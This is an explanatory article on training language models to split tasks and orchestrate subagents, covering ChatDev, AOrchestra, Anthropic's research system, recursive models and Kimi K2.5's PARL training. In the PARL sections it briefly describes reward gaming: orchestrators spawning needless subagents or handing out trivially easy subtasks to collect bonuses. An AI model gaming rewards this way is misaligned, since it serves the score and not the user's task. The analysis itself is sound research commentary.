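# Training models to decompose tasks and orchestrate their own subagents

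## From fixed roles to models that create their own subagents

Learned orchestration means training a language model to divide work among other language models. The trained model can split a large task into parts, start agents to work on them and combine the results, deciding how to do this for each task. Until about 2025, programmers made nearly all of these decisions in advance, specifying which agents existed, what each was for and the order in which they acted.

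A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, and the harness carries out the request and returns the result. The model then writes again, and this repeats until it gives a final answer. The harness is ordinary software, and it also enforces limits, such as how many steps an agent may take. The agent's context is everything the model takes as input when it writes its next words (its instructions, the conversation, and the tool results so far), and it has a maximum length.

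What a model does in a given context depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call the trained model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing actions based on context. Several agents can run on the same policy, each with its own context. The most important kind of training here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. Nobody has to write down which choices were good. The score, or reward, can be as crude as right or wrong at the end of the attempt.

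An agent's tools can include one that starts another agent. The agent that uses this tool is an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are subagents. An orchestrator asked for the founding dates of two hundred museums might start ten subagents, give each a brief listing twenty museums, and get back ten short reports. The searches stay in the subagents' contexts and never enter the orchestrator's. The trace is the full record of the run, including the searches.

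### A software company made of prompts

The first well-known teams of language-model agents, in 2023, had fixed roles and no orchestrator in this sense. Several copied the organisation of a software firm. In *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a user types a one-line request, such as one for the board game Gomoku, and a group of agents produces the program.

The agents follow the waterfall model, an old software engineering scheme in which design, coding and testing happen in strict sequence. Coding consists of writing the code and completing it, and testing consists of a code review and a trial run. A pair of agents handles each subtask. The instructor gives directions and the assistant answers with text or code, until they agree or reach a cap on the number of messages. At the start of every subtask, the framework inserts a preset prompt that specifies the pair's roles, their tools,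 how they should talk and when to stop. It passes only the finished product of a subtask to the next phase, because the whole conversation would not fit in the context.

So the programmers had fixed nearly everything about the organisation before any user arrived. Requests for a pocket calculator and for a hotel booking system went through the same chain. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) described a similar company with five job titles, from product manager to quality tester, whose agents exchanged documents and diagrams in set formats instead of chatting. Its code also fixed the order of work, including the three retries the engineer got when a test failed.

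Early results looked good. In Qian and colleagues' own comparison, 88% of ChatDev's programs compiled and ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. But a program can run without doing what was requested. To judge whether a program matched the request, they measured how similar the text of the request was to the text of the code, which doesn't check whether a Gomoku game follows the rules.

### Why the hand-built teams disappointed

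In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) investigated why teams of agents often did barely better than a single agent on popular benchmarks. They ran seven popular frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, and collected the traces. Six experts read 150 of these closely and developed categories of failure from what they found. Annotators who labelled the same traces independently agreed well (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then applied the finished categories to 1,642 traces. The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but these failure rates can't be used to rank the frameworks because they were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

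The list has fourteen modes of failure in three classes. Cemri and colleagues attribute 44.2% of the failures to system design. In these, agents repeat steps that are already done (the most common mode, at 15.7% of all failures), do not recognize that the task is finished, or disregard what the task asked for. Another 32.3% are misalignment between agents, where an agent drifts off the task, guesses when it should have asked another agent, or says one thing and does another. The remaining 23.5% are verification failures, where the agents stop too early, check their work badly, or do not check it at all.

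Cemri and colleagues tried two ways of fixing such failures in ChatDev. The original framework got 25.0% of a set of programming tasks right. Rewriting the prompts so that agents kept to their roles raised this to 34.4%. Changing the order of work, so that a run could loop back and finished only once a senior agent had confirmed that the reviews were satisfied, raised it to 40.6%. Despite these gains, more than half of the tasks remained unsolved after experts with a detailed diagnosis had revised the design by hand.

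These shares may not carry over to later systems, because they come from the models and frameworks of their time. The word "design" in the largest class is also partly an interpretation, since a stronger model might have coped with the same bad prompt. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private, notes that the agents in the frameworks behind the list share an orchestrator and a workspace. It reports that three of the fourteen modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) do not arise once each agent holds its own context. Those three make up about a fifth of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. Subagents with separate contexts may therefore avoid some of these failures, although a single subagent could probably still repeat steps by itself.

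### Letting a program search for the design

If people design such teams badly, a computer might do it better. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) gave the job to a language model they call the meta agent. Starting from an archive of known designs, the meta agent describes a new one in words, writes it as a Python function, and reviews it twice to make sure it is new. The harness then runs the design on sample problems, with up to five rounds of repair if the code crashes, and adds it to the archive with its score before the cycle repeats. This improves the program that calls the model without changing any weights.

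On visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, GPT-4 wrote 25 generations of designs and the cheaper GPT-3.5 carried them out. The third generation introduced a pattern of producing several answers, refining each, and combining the best, which later generations kept reusing. The discovered designs beat the best hand-made ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading-comprehension test and by 14.4 on a mathematics test. The puzzle experiment used only 60 test questions, on grids of at most five by five squares.

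Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, made the search more economical. They set it up as a plain optimisation problem: among all workflows W that the code can express, find the one with the highest score G(W, T) on a type of task T. Their program keeps a tree in which every node is a complete workflow. In each round it picks one, asks a language model to modify it, runs the result several times on validation problems, and records whether the change helped. It picks workflow i, out of n candidates with scores s, with probability

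P(i) = 0.2 · (1/n) + 0.8 · exp(0.4(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(0.4(sⱼ − s_max))

The first term gives every candidate some chance of being selected regardless of its score, and the second favours workflows that have scored well. Since the blank starting template always remains a candidate, the search can restart from it when it gets stuck. Across six benchmarks, the resulting workflows beat hand-made designs by a modest 5.7% on average.

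In *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), a search with AFlow took up to 20 rounds and about $44, and it produced a short, rather familiar script that generates a solution, refines it and then verifies it. The script follows the same steps for every problem, so automated search replaced the designer but still produced a fixed design. Zhang and colleagues distinguish workflows, which complete tasks through a predefined process, from autonomous agents, which make decisions as they go. Some later projects, reviewed in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), moved partway beyond fixed workflows by training a model to write a new multi-agent system for each query.

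### From prompting an orchestrator to training one

The next step was to let the model plan the work instead of following a fixed script. A developer can give a general model a tool for starting subagents and explain in the prompt when to use it. The model then plans as it works, and can revise the plan when the first subagents report back. Willison (2025), a programmer, had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the complication, but changed his mind after reading how Anthropic had built its research tool, in which a lead agent plans a search and starts subagents to carry it out. He had already found a simpler version in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which handed certain research jobs to a subagent through a tool call.

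Such an orchestrator relies on what the model learned about delegation in its general training, plus the advice in the prompt. The last step is to train the model specifically to delegate. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese laboratory Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train its early 2026 model to decide whether, when and how to work in parallel. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides orchestration into five decisions that could in principle be trained: when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. In a survey of 84 works up to May 2026, Zhang found no explicit reinforcement-learning method for training the decision to stop.

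Outsiders often cannot tell whether an orchestrator was trained to coordinate subagents or only prompted to do so. Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public example of training. The public documents he examined for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex describe agents working in parallel but do not disclose whether reinforcement learning targeted coordination.

### The bitter lesson

The usual argument for expecting the trained version to win predates all of these systems. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually levels off. A more general method then overtakes theirs by using far more computation, through search or learning. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers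 who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. Statistical methods displaced hand-coded knowledge of words and sounds in speech recognition, and neural networks displaced hand-made features in computer vision.

Hu and colleagues extend the argument to agents, reasoning that learned designs should replace hand-made ones, as learned features did in vision. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) applies it to management, his own field. He had predicted that people would have to organise groups of agents with some care, much as they build a company, but now says he was wrong. Codex started three agents when he asked it to brainstorm an article from many angles, and thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

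The anecdote shows a model organising work with very little guidance, though Mollick's rough sketch of the teams clearly still made a difference. It does not show that thirteen agents produced better ideas than one would have, or that training in orchestration was the cause. The larger argument generalises from past cases, as Sutton more or less says when he bases it on historical observations. Those cases also gave the learning system a clear target, since a game of chess has a winner and a recording of speech has a correct transcript. Delegation has such a target only where somebody can check the final answer. Sutton also doesn't say how soon the lesson will apply, and he grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, which may matter most to a company choosing a design this year.

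Even a trained orchestrator works inside a harness that people wrote. People also designed the division into one orchestrator and many subagents, and the rule in many systems that a subagent returns a short report. A strict reading of the bitter lesson would count against these design choices too.

### Where the plan is kept

Hu and colleagues claim that searching over code produces results people can read, which makes faults easier to find and helps with safety. ChatDev's workflow is readable too, because its programmers specified the order of steps, such as review after coding, in a file. A trained orchestrator has no such file because the way it delegates is encoded in its weights, so people can see how it delegates only in the traces of individual tasks.

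Planning authority is the power to decide how a task is split, who does which part, what counts as done and when to stop. In a fixed-role framework, programmers make most of these decisions before the work begins. Training shifts many of them to a model that makes them during the work. Planning authority might then be concentrated in a single policy that directs every subagent, or it might be spread out, since subagents make some choices themselves, the harness sets limits, and users can still outline the teams they want.

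Learned orchestration may also make it harder to trace what the whole system does to its causes. When a ChatDev run fails, an investigator already knows which agent had which job. With learned orchestration, the orchestrator creates the jobs during the run. Suppose the museum list comes back with a wrong date. The subagent may have misread a page, the brief may have been unclear, or the orchestrator may have garbled a correct report. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded any of these habits because most lists came out right.

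## What happens when a model delegates

An orchestrator starts a subagent with an ordinary tool call. The two agents often share only the brief the orchestrator writes and the report the subagent returns, so the brief has to include everything the subagent needs, and the orchestrator learns only what the report contains.

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes every request that one orchestrator made while answering a small research question from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks call for web searches, files and images. The question is how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" have a hand visible in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art whose title refers to that year's zodiac animal. The orchestrator, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached the correct answer, 11, using nine subagents at a cost of $3.06.

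### Four fields and a fresh context

This orchestrator could not search the web or look at a picture. It could only delegate a task or finish with an answer. Each delegation fills in four fields, which Ruan and colleagues write as a tuple:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

The instruction, I, states the goal and what counts as success. The context, C, is the material from earlier work that the orchestrator chooses to pass on. T is the set of tools the subagent may use, and M is the model it runs on. The instruction and context determine what information the subagent has, while the tools and model determine what it can do. The same four fields describe any agent, including the orchestrator, whose tools are Delegate and Finish. The orchestrator creates each subagent by filling in the fields, and the subagent lasts for one task. In ChatDev, by contrast, roles such as the code reviewer are defined before a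 user asks for a program.

In the first request, the orchestrator asked a subagent to identify the exhibition, find the set of figures, examine the images and count the visible hands. It noted in the context field that 2015 was the Year of the Ram. The harness then started a subagent whose context held this brief, the original question and a list of tools, but none of the orchestrator's reasoning. The subagent had up to 50 steps. When a subagent stops, it returns a result and marks it as done, partial or blocked, and a separate model condenses its trace into a few bullet points. The harness adds this to the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator chooses its next action.

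In the first brief, the orchestrator suggested catalogue numbers from memory that belonged to unrelated drawings. The subagent reported this, so in the second brief the orchestrator warned against those numbers and proposed others, which turned out to belong to a set of jade figures. The fifth subagent found that the snake's hands are hidden in its sleeves before it ran out of time, and the orchestrator included this in the sixth brief. By the seventh request, the orchestrator had settled on 11 as the likely answer. It sent three subagents to check and then finished.

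Across GAIA and two programming benchmarks, this system solved an average of 71.62% of tasks on the first try. The best of the other frameworks running on the same model solved 49.49%. However, this system cost $0.79 per question on GAIA, compared with $0.07 for a simple single agent.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the same arrangement in a commercial product. A lead agent saves its plan to a memory outside its context, because the harness cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word). It then starts three to five subagents at once, and each runs several searches in parallel. Working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But the lead agent waits for all the subagents to report before deciding whether to start more, so it can't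 redirect one that is on the wrong track, and one slow search delays the whole process. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

Early versions delegated badly. They started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and let agents distract each other with updates. Some briefs were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given this brief, one subagent researched the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both researched 2025 supply chains.

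Anthropic addressed this mostly by rewriting the prompts. A brief now had to contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Lecture slides from UT Austin add a budget and a stopping rule, such as stopping after one testable cause or 12 minutes. The third brief in the zodiac run met some of these requirements. The right-hand column below shows how a better brief for the same job might look.

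| | The third zodiac brief | A better brief |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Confirm that the set was in the exhibition, then count the figures with a visible hand | For each of the twelve jade figures, decide whether a hand shows outside the sleeve |
| Output | Only the final count | Twelve lines marked yes, no or unclear, each with the image or catalogue text it rests on |
| Tools and sources | Museum images or catalogue records | The museum's photographs first, then the printed catalogue of the collection |
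| Boundaries | None | Do not recheck the exhibition. Stop after 30 steps and list the figures still unchecked |

The output line probably matters most here, because a subagent that must return a single number has nothing useful to report if it gets through only seven figures.

Anthropic also wrote rules for scaling effort into the lead agent's prompt, because the agents were poor at judging how much work a question needed. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may use more than ten subagents. Training might teach a model to make this judgement without handwritten rules.

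A system in which Claude Opus 4 led subagents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. Anthropic gives neither underlying score, so this could be a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. Its one example is a request for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a task that splits easily into separate parts. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

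The gain also came with much higher token use. In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore doesn't show how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens. Anthropic advised against multi-agent systems for tasks where agents must share a context or depend heavily on each other, which it thought included most coding at the time.

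### The five decisions

Zhang's five orchestration decisions are easier to tell apart in a run like the zodiac one. The orchestrator there had little choice about whether to start a subagent, since it had no other way to learn anything. Most orchestrators can also do the work themselves, so it is easy for them to delegate too much. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that people often use several agents where one would do better. Traces are little help in judging whether an orchestrator delegated too much because, as Zhang points out, a run that succeeds with a subagent doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone.

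In some systems, the orchestrator picks a subagent from a list of existing agents. In AOrchestra, it chooses the subagent's tools and model, with a price list in its prompt. Ruan and colleagues had another model revise the orchestrator's prompt over five rounds, using accuracy and cost as feedback. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.12% to 75.15%, while the cost per question fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

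Communication covers what goes into the brief and the report, and including more does not always help. On 50 GAIA tasks, Ruan and colleagues compared subagents that received only an instruction, the orchestrator's whole context, or a selection the orchestrator made. The reported averages are 86%, 84% and 96%, but the scores for the three difficulty levels work out to 42, 42 and 46 tasks solved, or 84%, 84% and 92%. The selection scored highest on both sets of figures, though only by a handful of tasks.

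The orchestrator then has to combine the subagents' reports by summarising, voting or merging. Most problems arise when the reports disagree or differ in reliability. Zhang calls the usual method, a summary written by a language model, "lossy and uncalibrated", and found no system that explicitly models how uncertain each subagent's claims are.

Stopping is the hardest of the five to interpret from the record. In the zodiac run, the harness allowed ten attempts and displayed the number remaining, and the orchestrator answered on the tenth. Ruan and colleagues attribute that answer to accumulated evidence, but the orchestrator may have answered because it had run out of attempts. In other settings, a needless extra delegation does real damage. In AOrchestra's command-line tasks, every subagent starts with a fresh copy of the computer, so delegating again discards the previous subagent's work.

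### What a short report leaves out

Delegation is worth the extra writing of briefs and reports because models can't keep everything in one context. The context has a maximum length, and models get worse at using it as it fills up, a problem known as context rot. A subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a digest of the company's advice. Ten such subagents could read half a million tokens in total and return at most 20,000 to the orchestrator's context.

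Compaction is an alternative to delegation in which a single agent summarises its own history when its context is nearly full, then continues from the summary. *Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on BrowseComp, using a model with four billion parameters. Before training, the model scored 23.22% in one ordinary context, 24.80% with compaction and 21.64% with subagents. After training designed for runs with several contexts, it scored 38.86% with compaction and 32.46% with subagents. A larger model might delegate better, but separate contexts don't help by themselves.

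Xu and colleagues note that the value of a subagent depends on both its work and the handover, and they have a way to measure the two together. For a context v, they calculate

Φ(v) = (1/L) Σₗ log π(y*ₗ | x, v, y*₍<ₗ₎)

This is the average log-probability that the model π assigns to the L tokens of the correct answer y*, given the question x and the context v. This Φ is unrelated to the tuple above. The value of a report is Φ after the orchestrator has read it minus Φ before. A good report makes the correct answer more likely, while one that omits a key fact or misleads may make it less likely. Because the measure requires a known answer, it is useful in training but not in ordinary use. It could also reward a report that asserts the right answer without support.

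The zodiac run shows that a brief can omit relevant information the orchestrator already has. In its reasoning for the seventh request, the orchestrator quoted, without giving a source, a description in which every figure except the snake holds an object. It did not include the quotation in the brief. In the eighth and ninth briefs, it then asked subagents to look for a museum description that would settle this point.

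The briefs also conveyed uncertainty inconsistently. In the sixth, earlier analysis "suggested" that the snake's hands were hidden. In the seventh, the snake "definitely" had no visible hands, and in the eighth, the findings again only "suggest" this. A subagent could not tell from its brief which wording the evidence supported. The orchestrator had also added its own rule in the first brief, that animal paws do not count as hands. By the seventh request, it was treating this rule as part of the question, and it sent a subagent to check for paws.

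Subagents should report failed attempts, because otherwise the next subagent will repeat them. AOrchestra's command-line subagents list the steps that worked and the ones that failed, with reasons. Anthropic compares the loss of detail from one agent to the next to the game of telephone, and recommends that subagents save long results as files and return only a reference. This preserves the evidence, but the orchestrator still has to decide to open the file. Failed runs are also harder to diagnose when subagents leave material out of their reports.

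### A model that calls itself

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, apply delegation to the user's prompt. The harness stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session. The main model, called the root, receives only a few facts about the prompt, such as its length and opening words. The root writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece. It keeps the results in other variables and repeats the process until it has an answer. Only a shortened version of anything the code prints enters the root's context, so the context grows slowly even when the prompt is huge. The called models can make further calls, each of which opens a context for its own part of the problem. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes these contexts as a stack, in which the running model can read only the top context and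 passes only its answer to the one below.

An orchestrator that writes out every brief is limited by how much text it can produce, but one that writes code can use a short loop to start a call for every line of a document, or for every pair of lines. One of the tests, OOLONG-Pairs, requires this because its answers depend on nearly all pairs of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens. The text fits in GPT-5's context, yet GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly. It scored 58.0 as a root model calling the smaller GPT-5 mini, and 76.0 with calls nested up to three deep. The average cost rose from $0.16 to $0.39 per question.

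A second test supplied 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, more than fits in a single call to GPT-5. The recursive version answered 91.3% of the questions at an average cost of $0.99, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5 mini to read everything once. But delegation contributed little to that score. With calls to other models switched off, the same set-up still scored 88.0%, and an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file scored 94.0%. The main gain came from keeping the text out of the context. Calls helped more when the model had to interpret nearly every line. On the original OOLONG test, GPT-5 scored 44.0 alone, 36.0 with the Python session but no calls, and 56.0 with both.

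Deeper nesting could also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48.0 on OOLONG, but only 26.0 when its calls could make further calls. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

Even a strong model may split a problem badly. On a set of long reasoning problems, working recursively raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints on how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate 1,000 records of a much larger model working recursively. Its scores rose by a median of 28.3% on the four main tests, which were unrelated to the training tasks. They trained it only to act as the root, because they believed that a model that reasons well in general is already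 a good enough subagent.

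## Training an orchestrator while its subagents stay fixed

In January 2026, Moonshot released Agent Swarm, the multi-agent mode of Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, as Zhang, Kraska and Khattab did with their recursive model. K2.5 learned to delegate by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, using a method Kimi Team calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL).

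### From an attempt to an update

In swarm mode, the orchestrator can search the web, browse pages and run code, so it can do a whole task alone. It can also delegate, using two tools. It uses create_subagent to give a new subagent a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions that define its job. It then uses assign_task to send that subagent a brief, and the subagent later returns a single message. Unlike AOrchestra's delegation tool, these two have no fields for choosing a model or a set of tools, so a "physics researcher" and a "fact checker" differ only in the instructions they receive.

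PARL turns such runs into training as follows:

1. The current orchestrator makes several attempts at the same task.
2. Whenever it starts subagents, the harness runs them on a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved at an earlier point in training. The checkpoint's weights stay fixed.
3. The subagents' reports enter the orchestrator's context, just as search results do.
4. At the end of each attempt, the training program computes a reward.
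5. It then reinforces the orchestrator's choices in attempts that scored above the average for that task, and discourages those in attempts that scored below it.

For attempt j out of K attempts at task x, the size and direction of the push depend on

Aⱼ = r(x, yⱼ) − (1/K) Σₖ r(x, yₖ)

where yⱼ is what the orchestrator wrote and r is the reward. The program applies the same Aⱼ to every token the orchestrator wrote in that attempt, and further terms keep each update small. It leaves the subagents' own tokens out of the calculation. Kimi Team describes their outputs as "environmental observations", which puts a subagent in the same category as a search engine or a web page. The orchestrator has to learn what to expect from it and how to use it, but training does not try to improve it.

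Training an orchestrator takes a lot of computing infrastructure, because one attempt can start dozens of agents and every task needs several attempts. Moonshot's system runs up to 100,000 agent tasks at once.

### Why only the orchestrator learns

One of Kimi Team's two reasons for freezing the subagents is credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions deserve the reward. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents worked well. Suppose one of the ten subagents on the museum task guesses a founding date and happens to be right. If the subagents were learning from the team's reward, training would reinforce the guess. It would also penalize the work of nine careful subagents whenever the tenth made an error that left the list wrong. With frozen subagents, training can reinforce the orchestrator's ways of handling a bad report, such as writing a clearer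 brief or asking for a second opinion.

The other reason is stability. An orchestrator learns which briefs work by trying them on its subagents. If the subagents are changing too, a brief that worked early in training may fail later for reasons unrelated to the brief. *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a Moonshot AI help page for users, compares PARL to training a football coach while the players keep their existing skills, since the team would fall into chaos if all the players changed tactics at once.

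Moonshot also overstates the benefit of freezing when it claims there that all credit and blame then "clearly belong to the orchestrator's scheduling decisions". A subagent's unlucky mistake still lowers the reward of an attempt in which the orchestrator did everything right, and only averaging over many attempts can correct for that. Freezing also doesn't separate the credit for one orchestrator decision from the credit for another. Since every token in an attempt gets the same Aⱼ, a good final answer makes a vague brief and a careless summary more likely along with a sensible split.

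Moonshot changed the frozen subagents during training, starting with small models to save computation and moving to larger ones later. The orchestrator therefore had to adjust at least once to subagents with different abilities, and the subagents it directs after training may differ again from those it trained with.

### Two temporary bonuses

The reward for an attempt has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

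The last term, r_perf, scores the result. Moonshot generally uses a fixed rule to score tasks with a checkable answer, and uses other models to judge open-ended tasks. r_perf is the only part of the reward a user would care about, and the obvious design would use it alone.

An orchestrator trained this way may never learn to delegate. A model that already works well alone will probably delegate badly at first, splitting tasks poorly and writing vague briefs, and these attempts will score worse than its solo ones. Training then makes delegation rarer before the model has had a chance to improve. Kimi Team calls this serial collapse and describes it as a common failure. The r_parallel term counters it by rewarding the orchestrator for starting subagents.

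An orchestrator rewarded for starting subagents can earn that reward by starting many of them without dividing the task in any useful way, which Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. The r_finish term counters this by rewarding the share of subagents that complete their subtasks.

As an invented example, suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.2, and a correct answer and each full bonus are worth 1 before weighting. The orchestrator attempts a hard task four times and gets it wrong every time, but in two of the attempts it delegated and its subagents finished. Those two attempts receive 0.4 each, and the two solo attempts receive 0. The average is 0.2, so training pushes the orchestrator toward delegating (+0.2) and away from working alone (−0.2). Without the bonuses, all four attempts would receive 0, and training would not favor any of them.

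If the bonuses stayed in place, they could teach the orchestrator to delegate even when working alone is better. Suppose one agent solves a kind of task 80% of the time and a team solves it 60% of the time. Working alone earns 0.8 on average, while delegating earns 0.6 plus the bonus of 0.4, or 1.0. Moonshot therefore gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. By the end only r_perf counts, so working alone earns more in this example.

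How well r_finish works depends on what counts as finishing, which Moonshot has not published. An orchestrator could collect both bonuses by handing out subtasks so easy that no subagent could fail them. The final phase of training should remove such habits if they make answers worse. However, a pointless subagent that neither harms the answer nor delays it would not lower the orchestrator's reward, because the PARL reward has no term for total work. Kimi Team reports no training run with either bonus removed, so there is no public measurement of how serious the two failures were or how much each bonus helped.

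### Counting the longest chain

A limit on total steps would discourage delegation, since starting subagents takes steps too. Moonshot instead limits critical steps, a measure of elapsed time. It divides a run into T stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually in a single step, and may start a group of subagents that work at the same time. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

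CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ )

Here S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number that subagent i takes.

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which take 12, 9 and 30 steps. The stage takes 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator had divided the subagents' 51 steps evenly, each subagent would have taken 17 and the stage would have taken only 18 critical steps. A single agent doing the same 51 steps would need 51 critical steps.

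With a limit of 40 critical steps, the single agent runs out before it finishes, while even the uneven split fits comfortably. If the limit applied to total steps, neither would finish, and the team would be slightly worse off because starting it takes a step. Critical steps do not appear in the reward formula. Kimi Team describes them as a constraint on training and evaluation, so they presumably work like this limit, making solo attempts at long tasks fail.

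The measure rewards a good division of work, because splitting off more subtasks helps only if it shortens the longest chain. But it does not discourage waste. In the uneven example, the orchestrator could add a fourth subagent that spends 25 steps repeating what the others did. Total work would rise from 51 steps to 76, but the number of critical steps would still be 31. The measure also treats every step as equally long, although one page may load in a second and another may take a minute.

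### Tasks that favour working in parallel

Moonshot built a set of synthetic training tasks to suit this limit. Some need a wide search, in which the answer depends on many independent sources. Moonshot gives the example on its help page of looking up the weather in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Others need a deep search, in which several lines of reasoning proceed separately before the orchestrator combines them. Moonshot also added tasks modelled on real work, such as analysing long documents and downloading many files. An agent working through any of these tasks one step at a time would struggle to finish within its limits on reasoning steps and tool calls.

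The prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. It learns during training that attempts with subagents tend to finish and solo attempts tend not to. Kimi Team found that accuracy and the average amount of parallel work both rose during training. This would be expected if the orchestrator was learning that delegation helps, but also if it was responding to bonuses for delegating. Without the schedule on which the bonuses faded, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came after they ended.

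Kimi Team says that PARL does not presume parallel work to be better. The orchestrator does learn whether to use it, but Moonshot designed the training so that it usually would. It chose tasks that a single agent fails at, measured them in a way that does not penalise extra subagents, and rewarded the orchestrator for starting them. Even the description of assign_task in the published test settings encourages parallel work: "You can launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible, to maximize performance". An orchestrator trained like this has had much less practice at recognising tasks it should do alone, and none of the three benchmarks that Moonshot used to test the swarm focuses on such tasks.

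Written instructions can also replace the orchestrator's own decision. In Kimi Team's showcase, a user asks for a web page about a full playthrough of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, recorded in 32 videos totaling 24 hours and 40 gigabytes. The orchestrator starts one subagent for each video, and each subagent saves its analysis to a file. The orchestrator then reads the files, picks the best moments and starts nine more subagents to cut clips. One brief gives the start and end times, the output file name and the exact command to run.

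In its recorded reasoning, the orchestrator cites a rule in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, to use parallel subagents for any video over 25 megabytes. That rule prompted the first split, so although the run looks like learned delegation, it doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have delegated the videos without the rule. The orchestrator did decide on one video per subagent, and later on nine clips.

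### What the swarm gained

Kimi Team compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. WideSearch requires agents to collect large sets of facts, and its item-level F1 score combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of required items that the agent found. Moonshot's in-house benchmark covers open-ended web research, bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

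| Benchmark | One agent | Swarm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| In-house benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

On BrowseComp, the swarm narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 77.9. On WideSearch, it beat Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.2 as a single agent, higher than K2.5 working alone.

The swarm was also faster. Kimi Team measured how long each arrangement took to reach a given score on WideSearch, relative to a fixed baseline. To reach 30%, the single agent took about 1.8 times the baseline and the swarm about 0.6 times, a threefold reduction. To reach 70%, the single agent took over 7 times the baseline and the swarm about 1.6 times, which Kimi Team reports as a 4.5-fold reduction. The swarm's speed advantage was larger at the higher score, although its own time also more than doubled.

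It is not entirely clear what these figures measure. The technical report presents them as execution time, but Kimi Team's launch announcement describes the same 3 to 4.5 times as a reduction in critical steps, which it says translates into up to 4.5 times less wall-clock time. If the measurement was in critical steps, the actual time saved would depend on how long the steps took and how many subagents Moonshot's servers could run at once.

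### What the comparison does not control for

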